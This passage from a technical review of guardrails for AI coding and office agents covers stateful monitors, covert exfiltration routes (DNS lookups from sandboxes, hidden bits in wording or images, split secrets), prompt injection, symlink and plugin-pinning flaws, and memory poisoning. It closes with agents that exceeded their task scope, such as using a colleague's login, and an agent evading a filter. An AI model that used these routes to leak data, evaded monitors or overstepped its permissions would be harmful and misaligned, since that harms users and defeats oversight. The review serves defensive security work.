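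| Cumulative sum violation | A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 per order and $250 per day. It places three orders of $90. | Keep a running total |
| Context collapse | Each agent summarises the previous summary. The reviewer gets only one of the five facts that mattered and approves the application. | Decide again from the original documents |

The paper is conceptual. It reports no experiment or false-alarm rate, and its numbers are illustrative. It is most useful for matching each failure to a repair, but its examples vary in how well they support the claim that checks on single steps must fail.

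The purchasing example is the clearest because the third order is identical to the first, so a stateless rule can't allow one and block the other. A counter solves the problem with little overhead, as it did in the calendar experiment by Pandey and colleagues.

A monitor without memory can sometimes catch threshold laundering. If the call that issues the insurance quote included the account's total losses, a rule that checks only that call could compare the total with the limit. The total would serve the same purpose as the signed approval code for refunds. Somebody must still compute the total correctly, and Kurady and colleagues point out that a workflow with several such amounts may have no single step where all of them are final.

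The authority-creep example is weaker. Kurady and colleagues say that correcting an error doesn't count as authority creep, while making a judgement call does. But two of the three dismissed exceptions look like errors: one property listed under two addresses, and one past loss recorded twice. If so, the application had only two real exceptions, and policy didn't require a referral.

This ambiguity would also affect the proposed repair, because a monitor that counts the exceptions again must decide which ones are real. Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor may make the same mistake as the original agent if the two are similar language models.

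Context collapse is the hardest to repair. Every summary can pass a check against the previous one even as important details disappear. Kurady and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which facts that give context to other facts fell from 25% of the source to 9% after one round of summarising. Going back to the original documents would reveal the loss, but it would take nearly as much work as making the decision without the agents.

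### Turning a rule about order into a state machine

Many of these repairs need a monitor that remembers earlier steps. ContrAgent, built by Xiao and colleagues, is one such monitor. It describes each action by a fixed set of tests, such as whether the agent calls a certain tool, whether an argument matches a text pattern, or how the number of calls so far compares with a limit. The checking uses no language model, so the same run always gets the same verdict.

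ContrAgent combines these tests into rules using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order. $G\,p$ means that $p$ is true at every step from now on, and $p\,W\,q$ means that $p$ stays true until $q$ happens, or to the end of the run if $q$ never happens. The refund policy and the three similar policies discussed with the refund proof can be written as follows.

| Kind of rule | Policy | Formula |
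|---|---|---|
| Order | No refund ($f$) before the policy check ($c$) | $\neg f \; W \; c$ |
| History | No change to a file ($w$) after an anti-money-laundering check ($a$) | $G(a \rightarrow G\,\neg w)$ |
| Count | At most two transfers, where $n$ is the number so far | $G(n \leq 2)$ |
| Reconfirmation | After reading untrusted content ($r$), no sending ($s$) until the user confirms ($k$) | $G(r \rightarrow (\neg s \; W \; k))$ |

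ContrAgent converts each formula into a state machine. The monitor stores only each machine's current state and any counters, so it doesn't have to search the whole log at every call.

Suppose the office administrator adopts the reconfirmation rule. The firm adds a `confirm` tool that shows the user a proposed email and records whether they agree. The rule treats everything from `read_mail` and `fetch_url` as untrusted. The machine starts in the "clear" state and responds to three events.

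| Current state | Agent reads mail or a web page | User confirms | Agent calls `send_mail` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Change to "pending" | Stay in "clear" | Allow |
| Pending | Stay in "pending" | Change to "clear" | Block |

All other calls leave the state unchanged. The formal version adds a state for runs that have broken the rule, but a monitor that blocks the forbidden call never reaches it.

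This rule would interrupt the attack in which a false courier message gives a new address for Ms Okafor. When the agent reads the message, the machine enters "pending", and the monitor blocks the email with her contract until the user confirms it. This gives the user a chance to notice the wrong address.

As written, though, the rule puts the machine in "clear" once the user has confirmed one email, and the agent can then send a different email to somebody else. The confirmation should therefore apply only to a specific recipient and text. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* likewise recommends that approval of a payment name the exact payee and amount. The monitor would then have to store what the user approved as well as its own state.

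The rule would also raise many false alarms. An office agent reads mail before almost everything it sends, so the user would have to confirm nearly every message. Anthropic's study of permission prompts suggests that users who see many such requests are likely to miss the dangerous one. The administrator could require confirmation only when the recipient's address isn't in the customer database. This would interrupt the user less often, but it would depend on the database being correct.

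Xiao and colleagues also separate what the agent must do from what it needs from its surroundings, and call this pair a contract. A refund contract might assume that the company's policy service supplies valid authorisations, and require the agent to stay within the authorised amount. If the policy service fails, the monitor can report that the assumption failed instead of attributing the fault to the agent. In live use it blocks the action either way. Before putting a new rule into use, an administrator can also apply the contracts to old logs to estimate how often the rule would have raised a false alarm.

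Rules can depend on elapsed time as well as order. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, one rule allows an agent to export data only if the user gave consent within the past 24 hours. The monitor handled this rule correctly, but it was tested only on logs the researchers wrote, because the recordings from STAC and AgentDojo have no timestamps.

A monitor with memory must still recognise each event correctly, and one mistake can affect how it handles later calls. In an early version of the same study, the monitor searched tool names for "ack" to find acknowledgements, which it treated as approvals. The letters also occur in "slack", so adding or removing a Slack user counted as an approval and silenced every later alarm in that run. On the Slack tasks, the monitor detected 40.3% of successful attacks before the researchers fixed the error and 63.9% afterwards.

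## Ways for data to leave that the rules do not name

Requiring the office agent to ask before it calls `send_mail` protects the customer list only if the list can't leave some other way. `fetch_url` also sends text to an outside server, and `run_shell` can start any program that uses the network. Both tools depend on background services that the firm's rules don't mention. To keep data in, an administrator has to consider every path out, and there has never been a reliable way to find them all.

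### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. The customer can stop the program from reading anything more, but it is much harder to stop it from passing on what it already has. Lampson called this the confinement problem. He noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves the customer with no evidence.

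The program could write the data to a file that the program's owner can read, which Lampson called a storage channel. It could also encode the data in the bill for its services, since the owner gets a copy. Lampson called this a legitimate channel. Finally, it could vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program running at the same time can detect the message from changes in speed. Lampson used "covert channel" for channels like this, which nobody intended to carry information.

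The office agent is in much the same position as Lampson's program. Its developer may be honest, but an attacker who hijacks it through injected text can use it as the dishonest owner would.

Lampson said that confining a program requires listing every channel through which it could leak data and blocking each one. He conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Such a list has the same weakness as a denylist of commands, because it can leave out a channel. His strictest rule needs no list, because it forbids the program to call any other program. He thought this impractical in 1973, and it is impractical for agents because they need to call tools.

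### What a rule can check about outgoing data

A rule can check where data is going, as the office's lists of blocked addresses and domains do. It can also check whether the data contains a recognisable secret, such as a password or card number. But a message can pass both checks and still carry hidden information, as Metere (2026) points out in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*.

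Suppose an attacker has hijacked the office agent, and a customer working with the attacker asks it when his order will arrive. The reply goes to an address in the customer database and states only a delivery date. But the injected instructions can assign a different meaning to each of the many ways to phrase that reply, so the customer could learn the price in a competitor's contract from the wording.

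FIDES's labels might stop this reply if the planning model had read the competitor's contract, but they would then stop an innocent reply too.

The table sorts the ways out by what hides them from the firm's rules.

| Class | Office-agent case | Why the rules miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect of fetching or displaying | The agent opens a web page, and the address it requests includes a customer's phone number. | The call looks like reading, but the site's owner receives the full request. |
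| Supporting service | A program tries to reach an outside site. The firewall blocks the connection, but the machine has already looked up the site's name. | The rules cover connections and not lookups. |
| Permitted service that others can read | The agent saves a summary in a folder that the firm shares with a supplier. | The call looks like saving a file. |
| Ordinary message | The wording, length or timing of the agent's replies follows a code. | The message is harmless to read and goes to a permitted address. |

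### Requests that look like reading

A web request can send data to the server as well as retrieve a page. Displaying a message can also send data out, because some chat programs automatically fetch the links and pictures in it. The agent makes no web request itself in that case, so a rule for `fetch_url` never runs.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured leaks through web requests. In every run, the user asked an agent to summarise a web page. The harness fetched the page and gave the model its title, description and text, in which the researchers had planted an instruction to send a secret to a server they controlled. They judged each run by the traffic that reached this server, not by the agent's account of what it had done.

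The experiment varied the position of the instruction, the route to the page, and whether the agent was to send the secret whole or in pieces, with 30 runs for each of the 16 combinations. A request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%, though the abstract gives the probability as about 0.89. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server.

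In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer was the summary the user had asked for and looked harmless, so a check on the answer alone would have missed the attack.

The high success rate is largely due to the setup. The agent ran on a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, with a minimal system prompt, and the secret was already in the text the model read. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that these choices favour the attacker, but argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. The low success rates against frontier models in He and Zharmagambetov's competition give some reason to doubt this, though the tasks were different. The experiment is better evidence that checks on answers miss this kind of leak than it is of how often such leaks would occur in current products.

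#### Splitting the secret

In half the runs, the planted instruction was for the model to split the secret into four pieces and send each in a separate request. A filter that checks for complete passwords would probably miss a four-character piece.

The first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of runs with the whole secret and 26.3% of runs with the split secret. This relative fall of 73% applies only to the first request, not to total leakage. Averaged over the configurations, at least one request still reached the attacker's server in about 77% of the split runs, compared with 99% of the others. Lan and colleagues attribute the decline to the longer instructions, which gave the model more chances to make a mistake.

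Their figures don't establish how well splitting works. They define a measure of how often all four pieces arrive but give no result for it. They report sensitive data within the first three requests in only 15.8% of split runs. That is impossible under their definition, because the first three requests include the first.

They didn't test their filters on split secrets either, so the claim that splitting evades inspection of single requests rests on reasoning. That reasoning is sound, because a stateless filter can't combine pieces it receives one at a time. A monitor with memory could compare requests or limit their number. Provenance labels would also help, because a piece of a confidential record keeps the record's label however harmless it looks.

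#### Defences against the whole secret

Lan and colleagues tested each defence in 30 runs of the unsplit attack, which had previously succeeded every time. A warning in the system prompt reduced its success rate to 67%, and marking the page's text as untrusted made no difference. An allowlist of domains stopped all 30 attempts. The attacker's domain was not on the list, but the researchers caution that a real attacker might use a compromised site that is, or an approved site that forwards requests elsewhere.

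Nothing leaked past the content filters, but the results are hard to interpret. Without a defence, the model tried to send the secret in every run. The paper counts attempts in only 23.3% of runs with a filter for words such as "password", and in none with a filter for random-looking text. A filter on outgoing requests shouldn't affect the model's first attempt, and the model had no obvious way to know the filter was there. The difference may come from how the researchers counted attempts.

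### Name lookups

Before a program connects to a website, the machine has to translate the site's name into a numeric address. It sends the name to the Domain Name System (DNS), whose servers forward the query until it reaches a server responsible for the domain. The domain's owner can run that server and log the names it receives. If a name contains data, the lookup delivers the data to the owner, even when a firewall then blocks the connection.

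Data can leave through a name lookup without any software malfunctioning. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, and a name lookup fits that description well. In 2026, security companies reported that name lookups were open in the sandboxes that OpenAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS) provide for running code.

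#### ChatGPT's code sandbox

ChatGPT can run Python code in a sandbox that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains that the sandbox blocked ordinary connections but still allowed name lookups. A single malicious prompt at the start of a conversation could make ChatGPT leak later messages and material from uploaded files. A user might copy such a prompt from a website that presents it as a productivity tip. An attacker could also build it into a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that other people can use.

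The researchers demonstrated this with a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded lab results and described symptoms, and the researchers' server received the patient's name and the medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it had not.

Before a GPT sends data to an outside service, ChatGPT normally shows the user what will be sent and where, but it did not do so here. According to Check Point Research, the model treated the sandbox as unable to send data out, so it didn't handle the lookups as a transfer. A guardrail model could make the same mistake if it were given a wrong description of the sandbox.

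OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously.

#### AWS's code interpreter

AgentCore Code Interpreter is an AWS service in which agents run code. AWS had said its sandbox mode provided "complete isolation with no external access". Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that code in the sandbox could look up any public domain name and so exchange data with an outside server. The sandbox needed lookups to reach Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, but AWS hadn't restricted them to its own domain names.

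After Unit 42 reported this in November 2025, AWS changed its guide to say that sandbox mode allows DNS lookups and access to S3. It recommended that customers who need complete isolation run the interpreter in their own private network, where they can filter DNS lookups with a firewall.

AWS already knew of the gap, because another security company had reported it that September. BeyondTrust (2026) reports that AWS deployed a fix on 1 November and then withdrew it. In December AWS said it would change the documentation instead, and later described the lookups as intended behaviour. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the channel on 15 April.

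How much data could leak depended on what the interpreter could read. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit gave read access to all of a customer's S3 storage and stored credentials. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage even if no one knew about the lookups.

The private network alone isn't a complete answer. From a test on 26 April, Gębala reports in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that AWS had tightened sandbox mode, but that lookups could still leave a private network without the extra firewall. This is only one practitioner's test, but it agrees with AWS's advice to add the firewall. AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, an automatic check of customers' settings, counts sandbox mode as non-private, along with the mode that has full internet access.

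AWS's *Network architecture*, part of a sample design for coding agents, warns that a firewall for DNS lookups doesn't stop a program from connecting directly to an IP address, which requires no lookup. An administrator therefore has to restrict both lookups and connections. The filter also has to work as intended even when nobody is attacking, since an agent that OpenAI was training got past one on 20 September 2026.

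### Permitted places that others can read

When the office agent saves a file, the call includes the file's name and folder but not who can open it. A call that was safe before may leak data if the agent repeats it after a colleague has shared the folder with a supplier. An approved publishing pipeline can also make a secret public without the agent making any unusual call.

A check on such calls has to look up who can currently read the destination. Sentinel, Wu and Gong's system, does something similar with its database of who may see each document. The database must also reflect later changes, because an agent can save a file privately and somebody can share it afterwards.

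Outsiders can sometimes receive data through a file even if they can't read what the agent wrote. In one of Lampson's examples, the confined program can read a certain file but not write to it, while the file's owner can write to it. The operating system prevents anyone from writing to a file while another program is reading it, so the owner can tell whether the program has the file open by trying to write to it. The program can then send the owner a message by opening and closing the file.

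Lampson thought fairly straightforward techniques could close storage channels once somebody had found them. In this example, the system could give the program its own copy of the file whenever the owner wanted to write. The main difficulty was identifying everything that can act as storage. The office agent has a customer database, shared folders and a mail server, and their designers may not have considered what an outsider could infer from them.

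### Limiting how much can leave

Data hidden in ordinary messages is the hardest to stop, because the firm wants the agent to send those messages. Lampson suggested letting the customer choose the program's outputs to both legitimate and covert channels, with the operating system enforcing the choice. This might mean slowing the program down so that its speed no longer carried information. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 response that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

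Lampson also mentioned a cheaper alternative for customers who can tolerate some leakage, which is to limit the capacity of the channels. Capacity is the amount of information a channel can carry, measured in bits. If the agent can choose freely among $n$ acceptable versions of a message, its choice carries at most

$$k = \log_2 n$$

bits. With 256 acceptable versions, a message can carry 8 hidden bits. A secret of $S$ bits then needs $S/k$ messages, so a 256-bit encryption key leaves in

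$$\frac{256}{8} = 32 \text{ messages}$$

A busy office agent might send that many in a morning. Now suppose the firm limits hidden information to 16 bits a day, for example by allowing two such messages. The key takes

$$\frac{256}{16} = 16 \text{ days}$$

If the firm replaces the key every week, the attacker gets at most 112 bits of each key. The other 144 bits of a randomly chosen key are far too many to guess.

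The same budget protects some secrets much better than others.

| Secret | Size | Time at 16 bits a day |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a customer is in debt | 1 bit | Less than a day |
| A four-digit PIN | About 13.3 bits | Less than a day |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 16 days |
| 1,000 customer records of 50 characters each, at 8 bits a character | 400,000 bits | About 68 years |

A budget has an advantage over a list of hiding methods, because the administrator doesn't need to know what each of the 256 versions means. But somebody has to estimate how many versions there are. If each message carries 24 hidden bits instead of the estimated 8, two messages a day carry 48, and the key leaves in under six days. Estimating too high is safer, but it uses up the budget on harmless messages and delays ordinary work.

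The administrator also has to decide whether the budget applies to each recipient separately or to all of them together. If it applies separately, an attacker with ten permitted addresses can receive 160 bits a day and have the whole key on the second day. A shared budget prevents this, but then one busy customer can use up everyone's allowance.

### Measuring what is left

In May 2026 Metere described a monitor that applies this approach to an agent's outgoing text, images and audio. It removes variations that a reader can't see, standardises wording and spacing, and can send messages on a fixed schedule. It also gives each destination a budget of hidden bits that refills at a steady rate. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels suspicious messages.

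To test the monitor, Metere built fifteen encoders, programs that hide random bits in outgoing data, along with decoders that try to recover the bits after the monitor has processed the data. The remaining capacity is the amount that the decoder's answer $Y$ reveals about a hidden bit $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the bit before the decoder answers, which is 1 for a random bit. $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty left afterwards. The difference, called mutual information, is 1 if the decoder always recovers the bit and 0 if its answer is unrelated to the bit. Capacity is more informative than the share of attacks blocked because it measures how fast data could still leave. It also makes the claim easy to challenge, since anyone can add an encoder and rerun the test.

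With all its functions switched on, the monitor reduced fourteen of the fifteen channels to zero. The remaining channel is the overall brightness of each image in a series. Removing it completely would mean making every image equally bright, which would ruin the images. The monitor instead adjusts each image to one of eight brightness levels, so an image carries at most

$$\log_2 8 = 3 \text{ bits}$$

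At that rate, a 256-bit key needs 86 images. An attacker who hides a single bit in each image's brightness isn't affected, and only the daily budget slows him down.

Metere, the paper's sole author, works for Enclawed, the company whose product he measured, and he also built the encoders. A result of zero means only that these encoders no longer work; other methods of hiding data in the same messages may still work. He acknowledges, for example, that an attacker who hid data in coarser details of an image could recover all of it. He left this attack out of scope because removing those details would visibly damage the picture.

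The default settings also protect much less than the headline result suggests. They leave four of the nine channels in the text's content fully open, including the choice between synonyms. The monitor flagged messages that used these channels in every trial but didn't change them, because doing so could damage legitimate text such as tables and code. Metere doesn't report how often full enforcement damages ordinary messages, which a firm would need to know before switching it on.

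When the monitor only rounded sending times to fixed steps, about a fifth of the timing channel's capacity remained. Releasing messages at a constant rate reduced the capacity to zero, but it makes customers wait longer for replies.

Metere argues that no filter can reliably distinguish real sound from data turned into sound. The monitor therefore alters all images and audio except those with a valid digital signature from an approved tool, such as a speech generator. An attacker who takes control of an approved tool can have it sign anything until the tool restarts.

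The monitor works only on data that passes through it. A name lookup from a code sandbox doesn't go through the function that sends the agent's messages, so neither the rewriting nor the budget applies to it. The firm still has to find and close such paths separately, as Lampson's customer did.

Very short secrets can leak even through a well-monitored path, because an agent can convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message. The scheduling assistant described by Pandey and colleagues conveys one bit by offering slot 11 instead of slot 10. A monitor that rewrites the message without changing its meaning has to keep the slot, so the secret still gets through. A limit on outgoing information strict enough to prevent this would also stop the assistant from scheduling anything.

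## Reported flaws where the approved action was not the one that took effect

A guardrail can correctly apply the right rule to a harmless action and still fail because something else takes effect afterwards. The contents of a file may change, a name may point to a different location, or a later program may use the result in a way the check didn't consider. One version of this has long been known in software security as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which something changes after a program checks it and before the program uses it.

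Most of the evidence comes from security researchers who attacked commercial coding agents and reported what worked. A working attack proves that a class of flaw exists in a real product, but not how common it is, because researchers choose what to test and seldom publish failed attempts. Novee Security, Wiz and AIR, which published the main reports, also sell security products and benefit from alarming results. Advisories and fixes from the coding agents' vendors are better evidence, since a vendor has little reason to admit to a flaw its product doesn't have.

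### Output passed to a later stage

Many software projects run a coding agent automatically whenever somebody reports a bug or proposes a change. The agent is one stage in an automated pipeline, and each stage may have different permissions. Outsiders write many of the bug reports, so an attacker can easily use one for indirect prompt injection.

Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee, attacked the pipelines that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their own public code, using the vendors' default settings. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he explains that injected text only delivered the attack. The flaws were in the harness, where one stage relied on a decision an earlier stage had made for a different purpose.

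In Anthropic's pipeline, the harness approved a command because it appeared safe, and a later step published the output by default. Neither decision was unreasonable alone, but together they could publish a secret. A rule for the command would have had to account for who could read its output.

After Anthropic fixed each flaw that Meged reported, he found another nearby. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's advisory for one of them. Claude Code's web tool had pre-approved all of huggingface.co, where anyone can publish AI models. The harness checked only the site's name, so it allowed requests to every page there, including pages an attacker controlled, even if the user had restricted the agent's tools. An attacker who got text into the agent's context could use these requests to send data out. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163.

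The advisory rates that flaw 6.5 out of 10 (medium severity). Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, calls the findings critical, but he is describing the complete attacks, in which the researchers ran their own code and stole credentials.

OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces an advisory that Google published in April about two flaws in Gemini CLI. They received the maximum severity rating of 10.0. In one, the agent automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it when it ran with no person present. If the pipeline was reviewing an outsider's changes, the outsider could add settings to that folder that ran code. Novee's report, which The Hacker News (2026) quotes, adds that this happened before the agent's sandbox had started. No rule about tool calls could have stopped the code, because it ran without a tool call.

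The second problem was that Gemini CLI ignored the details of the administrator's allowlist in a mode that approves tool calls automatically. If the allowlist permitted one harmless shell command, the agent could run any shell command. An administrator who reviewed the written rules would have found nothing wrong with them.

Version 0.39.1 applies the allowlist in that mode and loads a folder's settings only if someone has explicitly marked the folder as trusted. Google warned that the change would break some existing pipelines. Operators can still mark a folder as trusted with one setting, so the protection depends on their knowing who can write to that folder.

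The flaw in OpenAI's pipeline involved `AGENTS.md`, a file from which Codex takes instructions. According to Underhill, one stage could write to this file and later stages would follow its contents, so an attacker who influenced that stage could control the later ones. Codex's default sandbox protects a list of file paths, and such a list can omit an important file just as a denylist can omit a command. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted input. Other organisations with similar pipelines have to separate the stages themselves.

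Meged infers that developers across the industry share a mistaken assumption about trust. He found related flaws at all three vendors, which supports this inference, but he was looking for such flaws and examined only three pipelines.

### Names that lead somewhere else

A symbolic link looks like a file but redirects programs to another file. If the office agent calls `read_file` on a link with a harmless name, the rule for credential files checks that name against its list and allows the call, even if the link leads to the firm's passwords. Adding names to the list doesn't help, because a link can have any name.

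*CVE-2026-25724* (CVE Reports, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code's deny rules, which checked a file's name but not its destination. Anthropic corrected it in version 2.1.7.

Wiz's *GhostApproval* (July 2026) describes a test of six coding assistants for a similar flaw. Each assistant worked in a project containing a link that looked like an ordinary settings file but led to a sensitive file outside the project. All six could be made to change the sensitive file, and they differed mainly in what the user could do about it.

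| Assistant | User's control over the change | Vendor's response by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Approved a prompt that gave only the link's name | Rejected the report; later versions warn about links |
| Cursor | Approved a change shown under the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | Approved a prompt that gave only the link's name | Fixed in version 1.19.6 |
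| Amazon Q Developer | Could only undo the change afterwards | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Windsurf | Could only accept or reject the change after it was on disk | Acknowledged the report |
| Augment | None, and no undo button | Acknowledged the report |

In several of these tests, the model's reasoning correctly identified the file behind the link, but the harness didn't pass that information to the person deciding whether to approve the action. In Claude Code, for example, the model's reasoning described the edit as a change to the agent's settings, but the prompt shown to the user named only `project_settings.json`.

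Anthropic replied to Wiz that the attack fell outside its threat model, the set of dangers a product is meant to withstand. The user had confirmed that they trusted the directory when they started the session, and had then approved the edit. Wiz objected that approval means little if the prompt names the wrong file. Wiz has the better argument, because a user who trusts a project has reason to expect its files to be harmless but can't know from that trust which file an edit will change.

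The companies' accounts of the later change are hard to reconcile. Wiz first wrote that versions from 2.1.173 onwards follow the link and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. Anthropic then told Wiz that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. Yet Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Perhaps the February warning didn't cover the case Wiz tested, but neither company has confirmed this.

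Anthropic's argument also depends on how long trust in a directory lasts. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI keep trusting a folder after any contributor changes anything in it. A user could approve a project in January and receive a malicious link in March. Mindgard reported this to all three vendors in February 2026, and all three closed the report without treating it as a bug. Asking again after every change would add many prompts, and users already approve nearly everything. A harness could instead ask again only when somebody changes a file that configures the agent or can start a program.

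SecurityWeek notes that Google owns Wiz, so Wiz was judging its parent company alongside that company's competitors. The fixes from AWS and Cursor are good independent evidence that the flaw was real. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that anyone has used the flaw in an actual attack.

Showing the true file name in the prompt would only partly fix this flaw. Few testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts rejected the dangerous command, so many users would probably approve the edit anyway. A deny rule that applies to the link's destination would block the edit whether or not the user notices the file name.

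Commands can be misread in the same way as file names. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reviews five security advisories from October. In two of them, for the coding agents Mistral Vibe and Roo Code, the harness interpreted a command differently from the shell that ran it. The harness detected only a permitted command, but the shell also ran something else. This flaw is separate from the problem of unlisted equivalent commands, and it affects allowlists as much as denylists. Mistral fixed it in version 2.25.4. Roo Code's developers had stopped maintaining it in May, so its users will get no fix.

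### Components that change after review

Developers extend coding agents with skills and plugins. Skills are files of instructions that sometimes include code, and plugins package skills with connections to outside tools. A marketplace may review a plugin and then "pin" it by recording a fingerprint of the reviewed code. Any change to the code would change the fingerprint, so a pinned plugin should stay the same as the reviewed version.

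In May 2026 AIR found that four agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't verify that they had received it. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that an attacker who controlled the plugin's source could substitute other code while the pin appeared intact. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the substitute could reach people who had already installed the plugin, without any action by them.

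The danger depends on where the plugin's code is stored, because GitHub blocks the form of the flaw that Claude Code, Codex and Copilot shared, but some other hosting services don't. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. By mid-September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of repairing it.

An attacker can get control of a plugin's source by publishing something useful and changing it later. In June AIR tested how far an unknown publisher could get. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that AIR advertised a fake skill for building web pages, and that every scanner AIR tried marked it safe. AIR says the skill, which collected only email addresses, reached about 26,000 agents.

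The other way is to take over a source that its owner has abandoned or failed to protect. AIR calls this SkillJacking and counts 925 skills taken from their original maintainers, with 134,000 agents using them. Help Net Security's account doesn't make clear whether criminals had taken these skills or AIR had shown that it could. AIR describes the whole attack as "proven end to end", but it demonstrated the takeovers and the failure of pinning separately. It also says that customers of its own marketplace and filter were safe.

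*Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a controlled test in which Yang and colleagues gave coding agents 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% of the time on Qwen Code. These rates give some idea of what a substituted skill could do once in place, but they don't measure how often one gets there. They suggest that the agent itself offers little protection, so protection depends mostly on the review and the pin.

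### Memory that outlasts the check

Some agents save notes for use in later runs. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false or malicious note saved among them, where it can affect the agent long after the original message is gone. Tampering is harder to detect in notes than in a plugin, which can be compared with its reviewed version, because notes are supposed to change.

Suppose the office agent reads the false courier message about Ms Okafor's new email address and saves the address as a note. A month later, an employee asks the agent to send Ms Okafor an invoice. The agent takes the address from its notes and reads no mail during that run. The reconfirmation rule requires the user's approval only after the agent reads untrusted content, so it stays in its "clear" state and allows the email. Labels like those in FIDES would stop the email only if the harness had stored the "untrusted"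 label with the note.

The *AgentLAB* benchmark includes attacks on stored memory. Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database* summarises *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, a study of 12 versions of agent harnesses. The study identifies a cause in how the harness assembles the text for the model, when it can turn content from a project, tool or skill into higher-priority instructions or store it for later. The `AGENTS.md` flaw in OpenAI's pipeline is a small example from a real product, in which the file carried an attacker's instructions from one stage to the next.

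### Checking again at the point of use

The remedy for all these flaws is to repeat the check where the result is used. Meged argues that harnesses label something safe early on and that later components rely on the label without testing whether it still holds. The second check often has to test for something different from the first.

| Early decision | Later use | What to check then |
|---|---|---|
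| The command only reads data | A pipeline publishes the output | Whether the output contains secrets, and who can read it |
| The file name is permitted | The agent opens or changes the file | Which file the name leads to now |
| A reviewer approved the plugin | The agent installs or updates it | Whether the code received has the recorded fingerprint |
| The agent may save notes | The agent takes an address from a note | Where the address originally came from |

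For files, the second check must apply to the same file that the harness then uses. If the harness checks a link's destination and then opens the link by name, someone could redirect the link in between. The harness can avoid this by opening the file, checking the file it opened, and then writing to it without looking up the name again. A rule in the operating system's kernel can work the same way. Wiz adds that a harness should show the user the real destination and never write to disk before the user agrees.

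A second check at a later stage is useful only if that stage has the information it needs. A program that publishes text can search it for passwords, but it can't recognise a confidential sales figure unless the figure arrives with a label. The administrator also has to know that the later stage exists.

Meged suggests an audit that can find these stages. The administrator traces every path on which a later stage with different privileges uses anything the agent can influence, including its output. For each item the harness has declared safe, the administrator checks whether something will publish it, load it as settings or pass it to a tool with broader access than the approval assumed.

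Suppose the office agent is allowed to save files in a folder for routine scripts, and a maintenance program runs everything in that folder each night with full administrator rights. The agent's `run_shell` call only saves a file, so the deny rules allow it. The harm happens that night, when the maintenance program, which the guardrail doesn't cover, runs the file with rights the agent never had. An audit could catch this by tracing which programs use the folder, but not by checking the agent's own permissions alone.

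The administrator has to repeat the audit whenever the pipeline changes, including after a security fix, because Meged used each of Anthropic's patches to work out where to look next. Some handoffs are easier to remove than to check. Underhill recommends isolating the stages of a pipeline and not letting them share a folder that agents can write to. In the office, the administrator could have the nightly program run scripts only from a folder the agent can't change.

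## Incidents in which no attacker gave the order

Suppose an employee asks the office agent to download last month's statement from a supplier's website, but the firm's login has expired. The agent searches the shared folders, finds a colleague's personal login in a document, and uses it to get the statement. No attacker had hijacked the agent, but it used the colleague's account without authorisation.

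The firm's four deny rules allow every step. The document isn't on the list of credential files, the supplier's domain isn't blocked, and the website accepts the login because it is valid. A list written against outside attackers covers the things an attacker would want, such as password files and hostile addresses. Here the agent exceeded the scope of its task, which depends on what the employee asked for, and a rule that receives only the call can't compare it with that request.

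In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents had gone beyond their scope and acted against real organisations. All the cases happened during tests, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They are good evidence of what capable agents can do, but a poor basis for estimating how often customers' agents do it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

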